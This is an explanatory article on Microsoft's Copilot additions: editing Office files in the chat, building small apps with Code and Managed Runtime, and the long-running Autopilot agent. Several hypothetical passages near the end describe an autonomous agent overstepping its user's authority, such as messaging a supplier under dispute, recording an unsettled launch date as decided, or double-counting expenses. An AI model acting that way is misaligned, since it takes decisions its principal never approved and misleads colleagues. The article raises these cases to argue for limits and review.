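People who started in the separate Copilot app needed more steps to get their text into Word. That same month, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Chat Arrives in Microsoft 365 Apps* (2025) described the existing route, which went through Copilot Pages. Pages use technology from Loop, Microsoft's tool for shared notes. Microsoft intended people to keep working in Loop, although Word was the more capable word processor. Microsoft was also adding a button to send text straight to Word.

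Microsoft then added Word, Excel and PowerPoint Agents, which created whole files from a conversation. The finished file opened beside the chat as read-only. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents*, users could request broad changes in the chat but had to open the file in its own program to change a particular slide, page or cell. Microsoft presented this as a sensible division of labour, "from chat-first creation to app-first refinement".

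In April 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* announced that Copilot in the panel could now carry out several steps directly in a document. For example, if a user asked for a pivot table, which groups and totals the rows of a larger table, Copilot would build it in the workbook instead of telling the user how, as Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* explains. Around the same time, Microsoft changed Chat on the web so that when a licensed user clicked an Office file Copilot had cited, it opened inside the chat instead of in a new browser tab.

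Office in Copilot combines these steps. The file opens beside the conversation, and both the user and Copilot can edit it there.

The Microsoft 365 Copilot app grew out of an app for opening and editing Office documents, which is why Microsoft has described it as "formerly Office". Microsoft turned that app into an AI assistant and has now put the editors back.

### A supplier tracker, from prompt to shared file

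One of the demonstration screens Office Watch reproduces shows a supplier tracker, a spreadsheet listing each supplier's output and OTIF ("on time, in full") rate. This rate is the share of orders that arrive complete and when promised. Suppose a purchasing manager wants a similar tracker for her own suppliers.

She attaches her delivery reports and asks Chat for a workbook with one row per supplier. If the workbook were part of a larger job, such as a yearly supplier review with slides and letters, she could give the whole job to Cowork.

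Copilot creates an Excel workbook and opens it next to the conversation. In Microsoft's example of the process, a user asks Copilot to turn research notes into a launch brief in Word, then asks for a more direct opening and a table comparing three options. Copilot keeps the earlier conversation, so the purchasing manager can likewise ask for "a column for late deliveries" without explaining the tracker again.

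She doesn't need to download anything, because Copilot saves the workbook directly to OneDrive. If she notices a misspelled supplier name, she can click on the cell and correct it, which is quicker than writing a prompt and avoids the risk that Copilot will alter something else. For larger changes, she can go back to the chat. In the regular Excel program, Copilot can add formulas, tables and whole sheets, draw charts and restructure data. The version inside Copilot should be able to do the same if it is as complete as Microsoft promises.

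When the tracker is ready, she can share it from the same screen. Her colleagues can leave comments, see who else has the file open, and edit it together, with each person's changes appearing live. A colleague who dislikes Copilot can open the workbook in regular Excel instead. Microsoft says that all changes sync between Copilot and the regular programs, which both open the same OneDrive file.

A week later, she can find the tracker in the Library, a page of the Copilot app that lists recent Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, along with Copilot Pages and AI-generated images. The Library includes files she made in the Office programs without Copilot. She can also start a blank document, spreadsheet or presentation there without a prompt.

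If Copilot damages the workbook, she can restore an earlier version from the version history. This works best when she notices the mistake quickly. If two colleagues have since entered a morning's worth of deliveries, restoring the old version also removes their entries from the current one, and someone has to put them back.

### What a chatbot's exported copy loses

Other chatbots can also produce a spreadsheet for download, some with working formulas, but Office in Copilot gives the purchasing manager a real Excel file that stays in one place while she, her colleagues and Copilot work on it.

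The formulas matter for a tracker. Say one supplier made 40 deliveries, of which 34 arrived complete and on time. In a workbook with formulas, the cell for its OTIF rate divides 34 by 40 and displays 85%. If the manager finds that the warehouse wrongly recorded two deliveries as late, she changes 34 to 36, and the rate and any chart based on it update to 90%. A table of plain numbers copied from a chat would still show 85%. She can also click on the formula's cell to check whether Copilot divided the right numbers, which is much harder with only the result.

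Corrections to a downloaded copy easily get lost. The manager fixes the supplier's name on her laptop, but the chatbot still has the old file. If she asks it for another column, she may get a second workbook with the misspelling back in it. With Office in Copilot, her next request applies to the file she just corrected, and Microsoft promises "no separate drafts to reconcile".

People who review contracts and policies often need to see exactly what changed. Word's tracked changes mark every insertion and deletion, so a reviewer can accept or reject each one. A chatbot that returns a rewritten contract as a new document may leave the lawyer to compare the two versions. Microsoft says files in Copilot keep their comments and version history, but neither shows line by line what Copilot rewrote. A legal department should check that Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes before it relies on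 the new editor.

The file also keeps its sharing permissions. If the manager removes someone from the tracker, that person can no longer open it, whereas she can't take back a copy she sent by email. But if Copilot took prices from a contract that only she may open, everyone she shares the tracker with can read those prices. Microsoft says files inherit the organisation's security labels, such as "Confidential", and a label may limit who can open the tracker. She should still look through the sheet before sharing it.

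Retention rules are a less obvious reason to keep the file in OneDrive. Many organisations must keep some records for a set number of years and delete others on schedule. Their software can apply these rules far more reliably to files in OneDrive than to copies downloaded to employees' laptops.

### How much of Office is there

Microsoft describes the editing in Copilot as "full", but its November update doesn't list the functions. Users can at least edit by hand with the familiar controls, comment, share and work on a file together. That probably covers most of the daily work of someone who keeps lists, writes reports and prepares slides.

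People who use Excel heavily have more reason to be careful. Many finance departments depend on macros, small programs stored in a workbook that automate repeated steps. Excel in a web browser has long been unable to run traditional macros, which need the desktop program. If Microsoft built the Copilot editor on the browser version, the obvious choice for an app that also runs on the web, it probably has the same limitation. Add-ins from other companies and very large workbooks may also cause problems. Microsoft also continues to add specialised tools to Copilot in the ordinary programs. It says October's additions included accounting and data-cleaning skills for Excel and a legal plugin for Word, but it is unclear which of these tools also work when the file is open in the Copilot app.

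Working offline is another reason to keep the desktop programs. *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella opened the Ignite keynote by apologizing for an outage that had taken down Outlook and Teams around the world the week before. During an outage like that, someone with Excel and a local copy of the tracker on a laptop can keep working, but someone who does everything in the Copilot app presumably can't, because the conversation, the AI model and the file all depend on Microsoft's cloud.

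### Phones went the other way

In the year before the redesign, Microsoft removed editing from the phone and tablet versions of the same app. AppleInsider reported in August 2025 that the iPhone and iPad version was losing functions such as formatting, entering formulas and converting Word files to PDF. The app had never been the complete Office suite, but it had been enough for everyday corrections.

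Microsoft replaced the editor with a preview of the file and a chat about it. People could still create a document by asking for one, but they needed the separate Word app to edit it themselves. Microsoft made the same change on Android. On both systems, users have to open the Excel app to edit a spreadsheet from Teams, Outlook or OneDrive. They can still search for files in the Copilot app, but they need the OneDrive app to organise them.

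Two users commenting under Microsoft's post about the iPhone change complained that they could see no reason for it. YannickF wrote that the old app was useful because "it meant I didn't need separate Excel, Word and PowerPoint apps", which saved space on the screen and on the device. ManNucRN had liked browsing and editing cloud files and using AI in one app, and now needed OneDrive for browsing, Word and Excel for editing, and Copilot for AI.

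Office in Copilot gives people on computers roughly what these two had asked to keep on their phones. It is unclear whether it also restores editing on phones. Microsoft's support page, last updated in February 2026, still directs subscribers and non-subscribers to the separate apps. The page may be out of date, since according to a note on it, Home is still rolling out and the app may look different from the description. For now, the purchasing manager should assume that she can read the tracker on her phone and ask Copilot about it, but will need the Excel app to correct a cell.

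### The household version

Microsoft also promised Office in Copilot to households. In September, Office Watch expected subscribers to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium to get it before the app's agent features, which would carry usage charges. It is less clear how far the rollout had got by early December, as Microsoft's statements about general availability in November don't distinguish between household and business plans.

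The main difference is the material Copilot can use. Microsoft said its earlier file-making agents could draw on the user's own files and notes in OneDrive when used with a personal account, and the new editor probably works the same way. A parent could turn a folder of receipts into a household budget, but Copilot would have no company records to check it against.

Households also have no IT department to set retention rules or confidentiality labels. This makes the app simpler to use, but file owners have to decide who may see their files and how long to keep them. A self-employed person who stores client records under a Personal plan makes these decisions without the controls that a business tenant provides.

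### Early verdicts

Office Watch welcomed Office in Copilot as a practical addition but wrote that very little would change for most Microsoft 365 users in the week of Ignite. It advised customers to "Believe Copilot when you see it", meaning they should wait until a feature appears in their own app before planning around it. Office Watch based this on its long experience of delayed features and did not test the editors.

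The claims that joint editing is smooth and formatting is preserved come from Microsoft, whose examples start with a new document. An organisation could run a harder test on a copy of a workbook that several people have extended over the years, with hidden sheets and formulas that refer to one another. It could ask Copilot to change one table while a colleague edits another in desktop Excel, then compare the result with the original to see whether Copilot changed anything else.

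## Code, a tool for building small applications from a description

Code is Microsoft's tool for the many office jobs that outgrow a spreadsheet but don't justify paying a programmer. The user describes a program in ordinary language, and Copilot writes it, runs it and changes it on request.

In the September announcement, which Gibson reprints, Spataro writes that office work has so far produced documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, and that Code adds small programs built for one purpose. These include trackers, automations, dashboards for testing different assumptions, web applications for a whole team, and widgets that stay on the desktop and show a few figures. Most of Microsoft's examples are modest, such as a calculator for a deal's value or an app that reduces a monthly routine to a few clicks. A more ambitious example is a simulation built by a business leader with a revenue gap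 in several countries, which uses live data and recalculates the results as she changes her planned investments.

Code has its own tab in the Copilot app on Windows, Mac and the web. Users don't need programming skills or a GitHub account, according to Quickenden, but their IT department has to turn on Code and supply credits, because the Copilot licence doesn't cover its use.

### An overdue-invoice tracker

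A bookkeeper might keep an Excel sheet with one row per invoice, showing the customer, amount, due date and any payments. Office Watch suggests the prompt "make me a tracker for overdue invoices that pulls from our Excel sheet".

That prompt leaves many details unspecified. Copilot asks clarifying questions before it builds anything, and it can use Work IQ to look for missing requirements in emails, meetings and documents. Copilot might ask the bookkeeper which sheet to use, or whether an invoice the customer disputes counts as overdue. Her answers become the program's rules, so they matter more than the wording of the first prompt.

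Copilot then writes the program. A simple first version could go through the sheet row by row, pick out each invoice that is past its due date and not fully paid, and calculate how many days late it is. The bookkeeper sees a table with the most overdue invoices at the top and a total underneath. She can work entirely in this live preview without looking at the code.

Code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains the damage if the new tracker crashes or tries to delete files. The sandbox doesn't prevent mistakes in the tracker's rules, so the bookkeeper also has to check the results against invoices she knows. For example, one customer has paid 700 of a 1,200 invoice, but the tracker lists the full 1,200 as overdue because it shows the original amount for every invoice that isn't fully paid.

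She writes, "Show only what they still owe," and Copilot changes the calculation, so the table shows 500. She can ask for a chart or another data source in the same way, or edit the program directly. She should then repeat her check on a few other invoices, since changing one rule can break another. Credit notes are a good test. If the sheet records them as negative amounts, a program that counts only positive balances will leave them out and overstate what the customer owes.

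The bookkeeper can keep the tracker on her computer for her own use and refresh it when she needs to. She can share it by publishing it to Microsoft's cloud, which takes no separate technical work because Copilot builds shared apps for Copilot Managed Runtime from the start. Anyone in the organisation with permission to see the underlying data can use the app.

That last condition could cause problems if, for example, the sales team wants the tracker but each salesperson should see only their own customers. If the only permission is for the whole Excel sheet, a salesperson who can use the tracker can also open the sheet and read everything, even if the tracker hides other people's customers. The bookkeeper would have to split the sheet or move the invoices into a system with finer permissions.

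The sales team may also want to record who has phoned which customer. An app on Managed Runtime can store these notes in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and lists, or in Dataverse, the database behind Power Platform. In November Microsoft also began a Frontier preview of storage in Fabric, its data analysis platform. Once the tracker stores these notes, losing it would mean losing information that isn't in the Excel sheet.

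### What Code shares with GitHub Copilot

Microsoft's phrase "the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot" refers mainly to a harness, the software around an AI model that lets it carry out a long task. The model proposes a step, such as reading a file or running a program. The harness performs the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes another, until the task is finished or reaches a limit. Hollan (2026) writes in *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry Agent Service* that the harness also manages files and keeps track of the working context. For the invoice tracker, the harness would open the sheet, save the program, run it and return any error message to the model so that it can correct the program.

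GitHub's engineers built the harness, and Microsoft then adopted it across the company. On October 28, Microsoft renamed it from the GitHub Copilot harness to the Microsoft Copilot harness. Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot harness across Foundry and Copilot Studio*, reports that the harness works with more than 20 leading models and already runs Code, Copilot Studio and several versions of GitHub Copilot. Microsoft can therefore put a newer model into Code without rebuilding the rest of the tool, and an improvement to the harness reaches all these products.

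The harness seems to matter a good deal. In internal tests, Microsoft (2026) found that agents passed more of the same tasks on the new harness than on the Standard harness in Copilot Studio, by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and 22.1 points with an Anthropic model. Switching between models made little difference. When a tool failed, agents kept trying to solve the problem in 84–91% of cases on the new harness, compared with less than 7% on the Standard harness. Agents on the new harness made nearly twice as many model calls, but better caching, which reuses text the model has already processed, cut the net cost of input by 15–21%.

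These are Microsoft's own results for agents, and it didn't test whether office workers got correct applications. Persistence would help if the Excel sheet were briefly unavailable, but not with the 1,200 invoice, where no tool failed and the program did what its code specified.

Agents built on the shared technology also use sandboxes. Nikoletich and Sanderson (2026) report in *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* that most teams at Microsoft give every agent session its own sandbox. Until November, the harness needed a separate container, a sealed-off software environment, for each session, which delayed the first answer and raised costs. Microsoft now lets many sessions share one running copy of the harness, but still considers a hard container boundary essential when an agent compiles code or runs scripts nobody has checked. Code does this kind of work regularly, so it presumably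 still uses containers.

A sandbox cannot fully protect the bookkeeper. Code can also work with files and tools on her computer, and a finished tracker needs access to the real invoice sheet. If she lets the tracker write to that sheet, a bug can corrupt her records. Read-only access would be safer as long as she only needs a list.

### Why Microsoft has so many ways to build an app

Code starts from an office worker's emails, meetings and documents, and the user doesn't have to see any code. Professional programmers use GitHub Copilot on large shared codebases, with tests and reviews, and Microsoft expects them to keep using it for their daily work.

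If the invoice tracker becomes important, the bookkeeper can hand it over to the company's programmers. She connects her project to a GitHub repository, a shared store of code and its history, and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that other people can inspect and comment on before anyone accepts it. The programmers then continue the work in their usual tools. A small firm without programmers would have nobody to take it over.

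Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building an organisation's own agents and workflows, typically for a whole business process. Since autumn 2026 it can also build apps. Cunningham (2026), in *Build business apps with Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio*, presents this as a way to combine apps, agents and workflows in a complete solution. For example, a finance department could have an agent that reads incoming invoices, a workflow that sends them for approval and an app that shows which ones are stuck. The bookkeeper's tracker needs only the app, so Code is the simpler place to build it.

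The feature most similar to Code is app building in Cowork, which began to reach Frontier customers on September 8, more than two weeks before Microsoft announced the new Copilot. Users with a Copilot licence start it with a skill called /app, then refine, test and publish the app by conversation. They can later edit the app in Copilot Studio. The main difference is that Cowork can build an app as part of a larger task, whereas Code is designed for making software, with access to the program's code, local files and a terminal (a window for typing commands).

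For someone who just wants a tracker, the choice between Code and Cowork will often be arbitrary. In *Copilot as a platform*, Niiranen (2026), an independent consultant, expects Code to become Microsoft's main route for making such apps. He regarded Microsoft's 2025 App Builder agent as little more than a demonstration, but he thinks what Microsoft has built behind the interface this time is sensible.

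### Copilot Managed Runtime

Microsoft built Copilot Managed Runtime to handle the work behind the scenes. Without it, the bookkeeper would need a server, a way for colleagues to sign in, a safe connection to the invoice sheet and someone to keep it all working. AI can write her program in minutes, but people have long needed the IT department for these other jobs.

Microsoft runs the servers and adds capacity when more people use an app. The app can stay within the organisation's tenant, and colleagues sign in through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, with the same account they use for Outlook. When an employee leaves and the IT department closes that account, the employee also loses access to the tracker. With a homemade app that kept its own list of passwords, someone would have to remember to remove the employee separately.

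Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime for Apps, Agents & Workflows* describes building, previewing and deploying as separate steps. The published tracker stays live while the bookkeeper works on the next version, and her colleagues see the changes only after she publishes them. Managed Runtime stores each app's code with Git, a system that records every change, so she can return to an earlier version if the new one is wrong. This doesn't apply to the app's data. If the faulty version has deleted the notes on phone calls, restoring the code won't bring them back.

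Managed Runtime connects to company data through Work IQ and through connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as a customer database. Millward reports that the Work IQ integration is meant to simplify data access and authorisation. Organisations set policies on which connectors, data and outside addresses an app may use. Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* adds that the service keeps audit logs, and that organisations with GitHub Enterprise can use their own repositories and normal review procedures.

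The service also accepts apps made elsewhere, including with other companies' tools. Manus, the maker of a general-purpose AI agent, plans to let its customers run their apps in their own Microsoft environment. Niiranen thinks the real purpose of Managed Runtime is to make Copilot the platform for such apps, whichever AI tool wrote them. Constellation Research's *Microsoft adds native app building to Copilot Studio* similarly describes Microsoft as betting on the link between easy app creation and company controls. The bet seems reasonable, since many AI tools can now write an invoice tracker, but few have access to company information such as who works in the finance department.

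### Errors and security flaws in AI-written applications

Research on "vibe coding", making software by prompting an AI model without reading the code, suggests that the resulting software can work and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. Each task was a feature that human programmers had once implemented with a security flaw, and the tests checked whether the agents' code worked and whether it was secure. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%.

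The researchers deliberately picked tasks where security is easy to get wrong, so the rate for an invoice tracker should be lower. The models in Copilot are also much newer. A working program can probably still have a serious flaw that its user can't see. The bookkeeper can check a total against her records, but she has no similar way to check whether an outsider could read the invoices.

Scans of finished applications are closer to the situation of people who don't program. In spring 2025, Matt Palmer of Replit and a colleague examined 1,645 web applications from the showcase of Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions. In 170 of them, about 10%, the makers had not properly restricted who could read the app's database, so strangers could get at data including names, email addresses and financial information. Replit competes with Lovable, but the flaw was real.

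The security company Escape reported similar problems in October 2025, after checking more than 5,600 publicly accessible apps from several such services. It found over 2,000 serious vulnerabilities, more than 400 exposed secrets such as access keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, some of it medical or financial. Escape sells security testing, so it has an interest in finding flaws, but it looked at the apps only from outside and could easily have missed others.

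In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder had said publicly that he hadn't written any of its code, left its database open. The security company Wiz found that outsiders could read about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

Managed Runtime should prevent many failures of this kind. A stranger who finds the address of the bookkeeper's tracker still has to sign in through Entra, and the rules for reading company data don't depend on the AI model writing them. There are still risks inside the company. For example, if the tracker copies customers' bank details into its own storage, the permissions on the original sheet may no longer protect them, and the bookkeeper would have to give the new storage equally strict rules.

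Secure hosting also doesn't make the figures correct. No comparable study of apps made with Code is known, so there is no basis yet for estimating how many contain a wrong rule like the one that turned 500 into 1,200.

### Who looks after the applications?

Microsoft wants making an app to feel like making a Word document. Office Watch finds this appealing but warns that offices could soon be full of homemade apps that nobody maintains. Companies already have plenty of forgotten Word documents, most of which do little harm, but a forgotten app can keep running, and people may keep trusting its figures.

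Suppose the bookkeeper, the only person who knows how the tracker works, moves to another job, and her successor renames the "Due date" column to "Payment due". If the tracker shows an error, somebody will probably report it. But if it shows an empty list, the sales team will conclude that every customer has paid, and it may take weeks before anyone wonders why the list is empty.

Offices have had this problem for decades. Many depend on a workbook whose author retired years ago and whose macros no one dares to change. An app on Managed Runtime is at least in a known place with a record of its changes, and a successor can ask Copilot to explain the code. But writing macros took skill and patience, which limited how many people made. Code removes most of that effort, so a department that once had three such workbooks might end up with thirty apps.

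Office Watch reports one analyst's suggestion that every published app should have a named owner and a review date. A named owner gives the sales team someone to call, which solves the most common problem with little effort. But the name has to be updated when that person leaves, and being named as the owner doesn't mean the replacement knows how the app works. A useful handover would include the original description, the rules for disputed invoices and a few test cases with known answers.

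The review date helps with apps that are no longer useful. At each review, the owner can check the test cases, look at who still has access and delete the tracker if nobody needs it. A yearly review would still leave the empty list in place for up to a year. To catch it sooner, the bookkeeper could ask Code to build in an automatic warning from the start for when the number of overdue invoices suddenly falls to zero, but she would have to think of this herself.

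Administrators also get a list of published apps, with monitoring, in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where they manage the organisation's services. The list includes apps from Code, Cowork and other tools that publish to Managed Runtime. An IT department can therefore find an app even if its maker never mentioned it, which was often impossible with a workbook on somebody's laptop. For apps from Cowork and Copilot Studio, Microsoft also gives each maker an isolated personal environment by default and applies the organisation's policies when the app is created (Microsoft, 2026). This makes one person's experiment less likely to disrupt other people's work.

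The list shows which apps exist, but not whether they work correctly, for example whether the invoice tracker uses the right definition of "overdue". With several hundred entries, nobody in IT will have time to check each one. It therefore makes sense to sort the list by risk. A widget that shows one person's sales figures needs little attention, but a programmer should review any app that stores personal data or changes financial records before colleagues rely on it.

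Apps that stay on one person's computer are harder to manage. The list covers published apps, so a tracker that the bookkeeper keeps for herself presumably doesn't appear on it, even if it holds a copy of every customer's debts. Companies could require employees to publish any app that uses customer data, but they would have to rely on them to know and follow the rule.

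## Autopilot, an agent that keeps working in the background

Autopilot is Microsoft's agent for ongoing jobs, such as checking an invoice tracker made with Code and writing to customers with overdue invoices, which someone would otherwise have to do. The user gives it a goal, and it works towards that goal for days or weeks without a new prompt for each step. *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes it as the part of Copilot for ongoing responsibilities rather than single questions or tasks. Microsoft charges for its use on top of the Copilot licence.

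### From OpenClaw to Scout

Constantin, citing GeekWire, reports that Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that attracted wide attention in early 2026. OpenClaw runs continuously, remembers earlier work, and uses tools to act for its owner across many programs. People can host it themselves and choose which AI model it uses. *Microsoft Announces AI Autopilot* reports that Omar Shahine, a Microsoft veteran and corporate vice president, took charge of a new team to bring assistants based on OpenClaw to Microsoft 365.

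Companies have good reason to hesitate before letting employees install such an agent. If it signs in with an employee's own password, the IT department can't easily tell which emails the employee sent and which the agent sent. Jacob Andreou, who runs the Copilot team, told reporters that the autonomy and flexibility that make a long-running agent excellent also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

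Scout was Microsoft's first attempt to solve this. On June 2, 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduced it as the first of a new class of agents called Autopilots, which are always on, work autonomously under their own identity and act on a user's behalf. TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* reports that Nadella called them "enterprise-grade Claws". Microsoft built Scout on OpenClaw and added its own controls. Scout had its own Entra account, and its credentials covered only the task at hand and did not appear in logs. From this work, Microsoft also contributed a check to the OpenClaw project that shows organisations whether their OpenClaw setup meets their security rules.

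Scout mostly did secretarial work. It could arrange meetings across time zones, prepare material for them, reserve calendar time before a deadline and point out stalled decisions. Users talked to it in Teams. A desktop app also gave it access to the browser, to files and programs on the user's computer, and to outside tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

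More than 3,000 Microsoft employees had tested early versions by then, according to The American Bazaar's *Microsoft launches Scout AI assistant to automate workplace tasks* (2026). Customers first needed membership of the Frontier program, a policy in Intune (Microsoft's service for managing devices), a signed opt-in and a GitHub Copilot licence, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work*. The GitHub Copilot licence was an odd requirement for an agent that schedules meetings, and it probably meant that early users mostly worked in or closely with IT departments.

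### From the desktop to the cloud

In September Microsoft renamed Scout "Autopilot", which was already the name for the whole class of agents it belongs to. The new name is easy to confuse with Windows Autopilot, an older Microsoft service that sets up new company computers. Developers also still use "autopilot" for any agent of this class that they build.

The more important change was where the agent runs. Scout's users had to install a program, though Microsoft had described Scout as working across cloud, desktop and web. *New Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) simplifies a little when it sums up Scout as AI running on the local machine. Autopilot runs in Microsoft's cloud and keeps working after the user switches off the laptop. If a supplier in Taiwan answers an email at three in the morning, the agent can deal with the answer before the user gets up.

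Moving to the cloud also means that Autopilot can't access files stored only on the user's laptop. But administrators can decide whether Autopilot may work only in the cloud or also on computers that the company manages.

It is unclear how much of OpenClaw is left in Autopilot. Microsoft's November description of Autopilot doesn't mention OpenClaw. Scout began as OpenClaw with Microsoft's controls added. Quickenden contrasts Autopilot with OpenClaw, arguing that Microsoft designed Autopilot around company identity and permissions from the start instead of securing a highly autonomous agent afterwards. That may be a fair description of the current product, but it doesn't match Scout's origin. The OpenClaw project is developing similar controls in OpenClaw Enterprise, which in November was still unfinished software for internal pilots.

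### The parts of an Autopilot

Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (November 20) describes an agent with its own identity, a cloud computer, plugins, skills, goals and routines. These features and its memory let it do things that Cowork can't.

An Autopilot's identity is an entry in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for registering and limiting agents. It has its own name, and colleagues can mention it in Teams and Outlook much as they would a person. Cowork's automations, by contrast, run under the user's account, so colleagues can't address them separately.

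In *Autopilots*, Baeke (2026), a developer, describes using Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI systems, to make an autopilot called DocHelper that reads documents and extracts the important details. DocHelper has a mailbox, a Teams account, a place in the organisation chart and a human manager who is responsible for it. It also replies when people mention it in a comment in a Word file. A blueprint, a kind of job description for all agents of one type, requests permissions such as reading the mail sent to the agent, and an administrator has to grant them. DocHelper serves a whole organisation, whereas the Autopilot in Copilot belongs to one user, and it is unclear whether a personal Autopilot also gets its own mailbox.

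The memory holds the user's priorities and preferences and carries context from one conversation or project to the next. Cowork also has a memory, through Work IQ, but an Autopilot depends more on its memory because it has to keep track of unfinished tasks. If it asked a printer on Monday for a proof by Thursday, it has to check on Thursday whether the proof has arrived. If the user and the printer agree on a later date by phone and the memory isn't updated, the Autopilot may still send a reminder on Thursday. At the launch of Scout, TechRadar reported that users would have full control over their agent's memory, so they can presumably correct the date if they remember to.

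Each Autopilot also has computing power reserved for it around the clock. An Autopilot can wait for a week and then continue, whereas Cowork stops once it returns a finished product. An Autopilot can also use what Microsoft calls a Remote Computer, where it opens a web browser and fills in pages as a person would. This helps with the many business systems that have no connector.

Plugins connect the Autopilot to Work IQ, other agents, and business services from Microsoft and other companies. Skills let it produce Word documents, Excel workbooks, or designs in Figma, a tool for designing apps and websites. These are the parts most similar to Cowork, which also has plugins and skills, though an Autopilot can choose when to use them.

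Finally, users can write goals and routines in ordinary language. A routine repeats, like a daily email on the status of a product launch. Cowork can do that with a scheduled automation, so a person who wants only the daily email hardly needs an Autopilot. A goal is more open. Microsoft's example is keeping a procurement process on track. No single event triggers the work and the user doesn't list the steps, so the Autopilot has to work out which messages concern the purchase, whether anything is late and what to do about it. Millward says it can watch channels, follow up on threads and return to a project later without being prompted. This freedom to choose the next step is the main reason to use an Autopilot, but it also causes most of the difficulties.

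### Setting one up

Suppose a marketing manager is preparing to launch a coffee machine. Once her IT department has given her access, she selects "Create your Autopilot" in the Copilot app, picks its look and names it Robin. Copilot then suggests goals, and she chooses "stay ahead of my commitments".

Microsoft says the Autopilot next maps the user's work commitments, collaborators and work patterns, but doesn't explain how. The obvious sources are her mail, calendar and chats. Such a map can easily give too much weight to whatever appears most often. She may exchange ten messages a day with the photographer and one a month with the company's safety engineer, who can stop the launch.

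Robin then proposes a plan and starts work only after she approves it. She should read this plan more carefully than she would a draft email, because her approval covers work that nobody can foresee in detail. For example, if the plan says "follow up with suppliers who haven't answered", Robin could send a reminder three weeks later to a supplier the company is about to sue. A limit written into the goal, such as requiring Robin to ask before it contacts anyone outside the company, would prevent this, but she would have a few more questions to answer.

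Microsoft promises that all this takes minutes, and its video shows it done in about a minute and a half, but most people will need longer to choose sensible limits.

### The expense report

Adam Sheppard, the principal product manager for Autopilot, demonstrates two longer jobs in the same video, each in a little over a minute. Microsoft picked the tasks and data, so the demonstrations show how Autopilot is meant to work but not how often it succeeds.

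In one of them, Autopilot prepares an expense report. If the marketing manager came back from a trade fair with a dozen receipts in her inbox, she could give the job to Robin, which would find the receipts and build the report. It would then open the company's expense system in the browser on its Remote Computer and enter the items line by line. Before submitting the form, it would stop and ask her whether to send the claim, change it or cancel it. In most companies, a superior or the finance department would then decide whether to pay the claim, but Microsoft's demonstration ends before that.

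Microsoft is right to have her check the claim before it is submitted, because correcting it then is easier and less embarrassing than withdrawing it later. Robin does the tedious typing, but she is still responsible for making an honest claim, and the form shows her only what Robin entered. If the hotel sent a booking confirmation for €420 and later an invoice for €436, which included a local tax, an agent that treats both emails as receipts will claim €856 for one stay. Both lines look plausible, and she will notice the error only if she remembers that she stayed in one hotel or goes back to the emails. Private purchases in the same inbox could end up in the claim just as easily.

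### The product launch in Teams

The other demonstration is set in a Teams group conversation about a product launch. Someone mentions the Autopilot in the thread, and it drafts a decision document and books a call with the members.

People make several decisions here, though fewer of them are explicit. Someone brings the Autopilot into the conversation, each colleague can accept or decline the call, and the group, or whoever has the authority, has to settle the launch date. Microsoft doesn't mention a check before the group sees the drafted document or before the invitation goes out. Whether there is one may depend on the approval settings, which administrators control. In Cowork, by contrast, the user normally sees a preview of an invitation before it is sent.

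The missing check matters little for the call, because anyone can move a meeting, but it matters more for the document. Suppose the coffee machine's team has argued about May 12 and May 19, and the thread ends with a designer writing, "Fine, the 19th then." An Autopilot might record May 19 as decided, although the designer has no authority over the date and the sales director hasn't read the thread. Once the date appears in a document, other people will start to plan around it. Microsoft's caption for the scene describes "the whole team aligned" at the end, but a draft and a calendar entry can't achieve that.

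In another, shorter scene in the video, Autopilot brings up matters that need the user's decision, such as a supplier's purchase order with a deadline, and lists the possible actions. Here the user clearly makes the decision, and Autopilot helps by flagging the deadline in time.

### What people outside the demonstrations report

Quickenden describes another example from the Ignite stage, an Autopilot called Sebastian that had prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them and queued them for its user to edit. He was impressed, but he was writing about what he saw on stage, and Autopilot was still coming, according to the headline.

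No customer is known to have given a detailed account of using the new Autopilot so far. The closest is Microsoft's description of its own staff's experience with Scout, an earlier desktop version. Microsoft said in June that Scout was taking on coordination, revealing risks earlier and keeping work moving without constant prompting. It gave no figures, and the employees were testing their own employer's product. Baeke built a different autopilot and found that the code had to do more than readers might expect, but this is little evidence of how well a finished Autopilot handles somebody's mail.

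### When should it interrupt?

Microsoft promises that Autopilot will involve the user only in the decisions that need them, though a good human assistant takes months to learn which decisions those are.

Suppose it takes the marketing manager two minutes to answer a question from Robin, and she would need forty minutes to fix a mistake. If her answer would prevent the mistake, Robin should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is higher than 2 in 40, or 5%. Robin can send a reminder to a colleague down the hall without asking, because a mistake there would do almost no harm, but it should ask before quoting a price to a large retailer, even if it is 99% sure.

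An agent has to estimate both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, and the harm often depends on things nobody has written down. For example, the manager knows that the retailer's buyer is annoyed about last year's late deliveries. If she heard this over lunch, Robin has no record of it and will treat the next message to the buyer as routine.

Users also get lopsided feedback. She notices every unnecessary question at once because it interrupts her, but when Robin should have asked and didn't, she may learn of it weeks later or never. Someone who adjusts an agent based on what annoys her will therefore tend to give it too much freedom. One remedy is a routine in which Robin sends her a list every Friday of the messages it sent and the meetings it moved without asking. She could then tighten the limits based on what it did.

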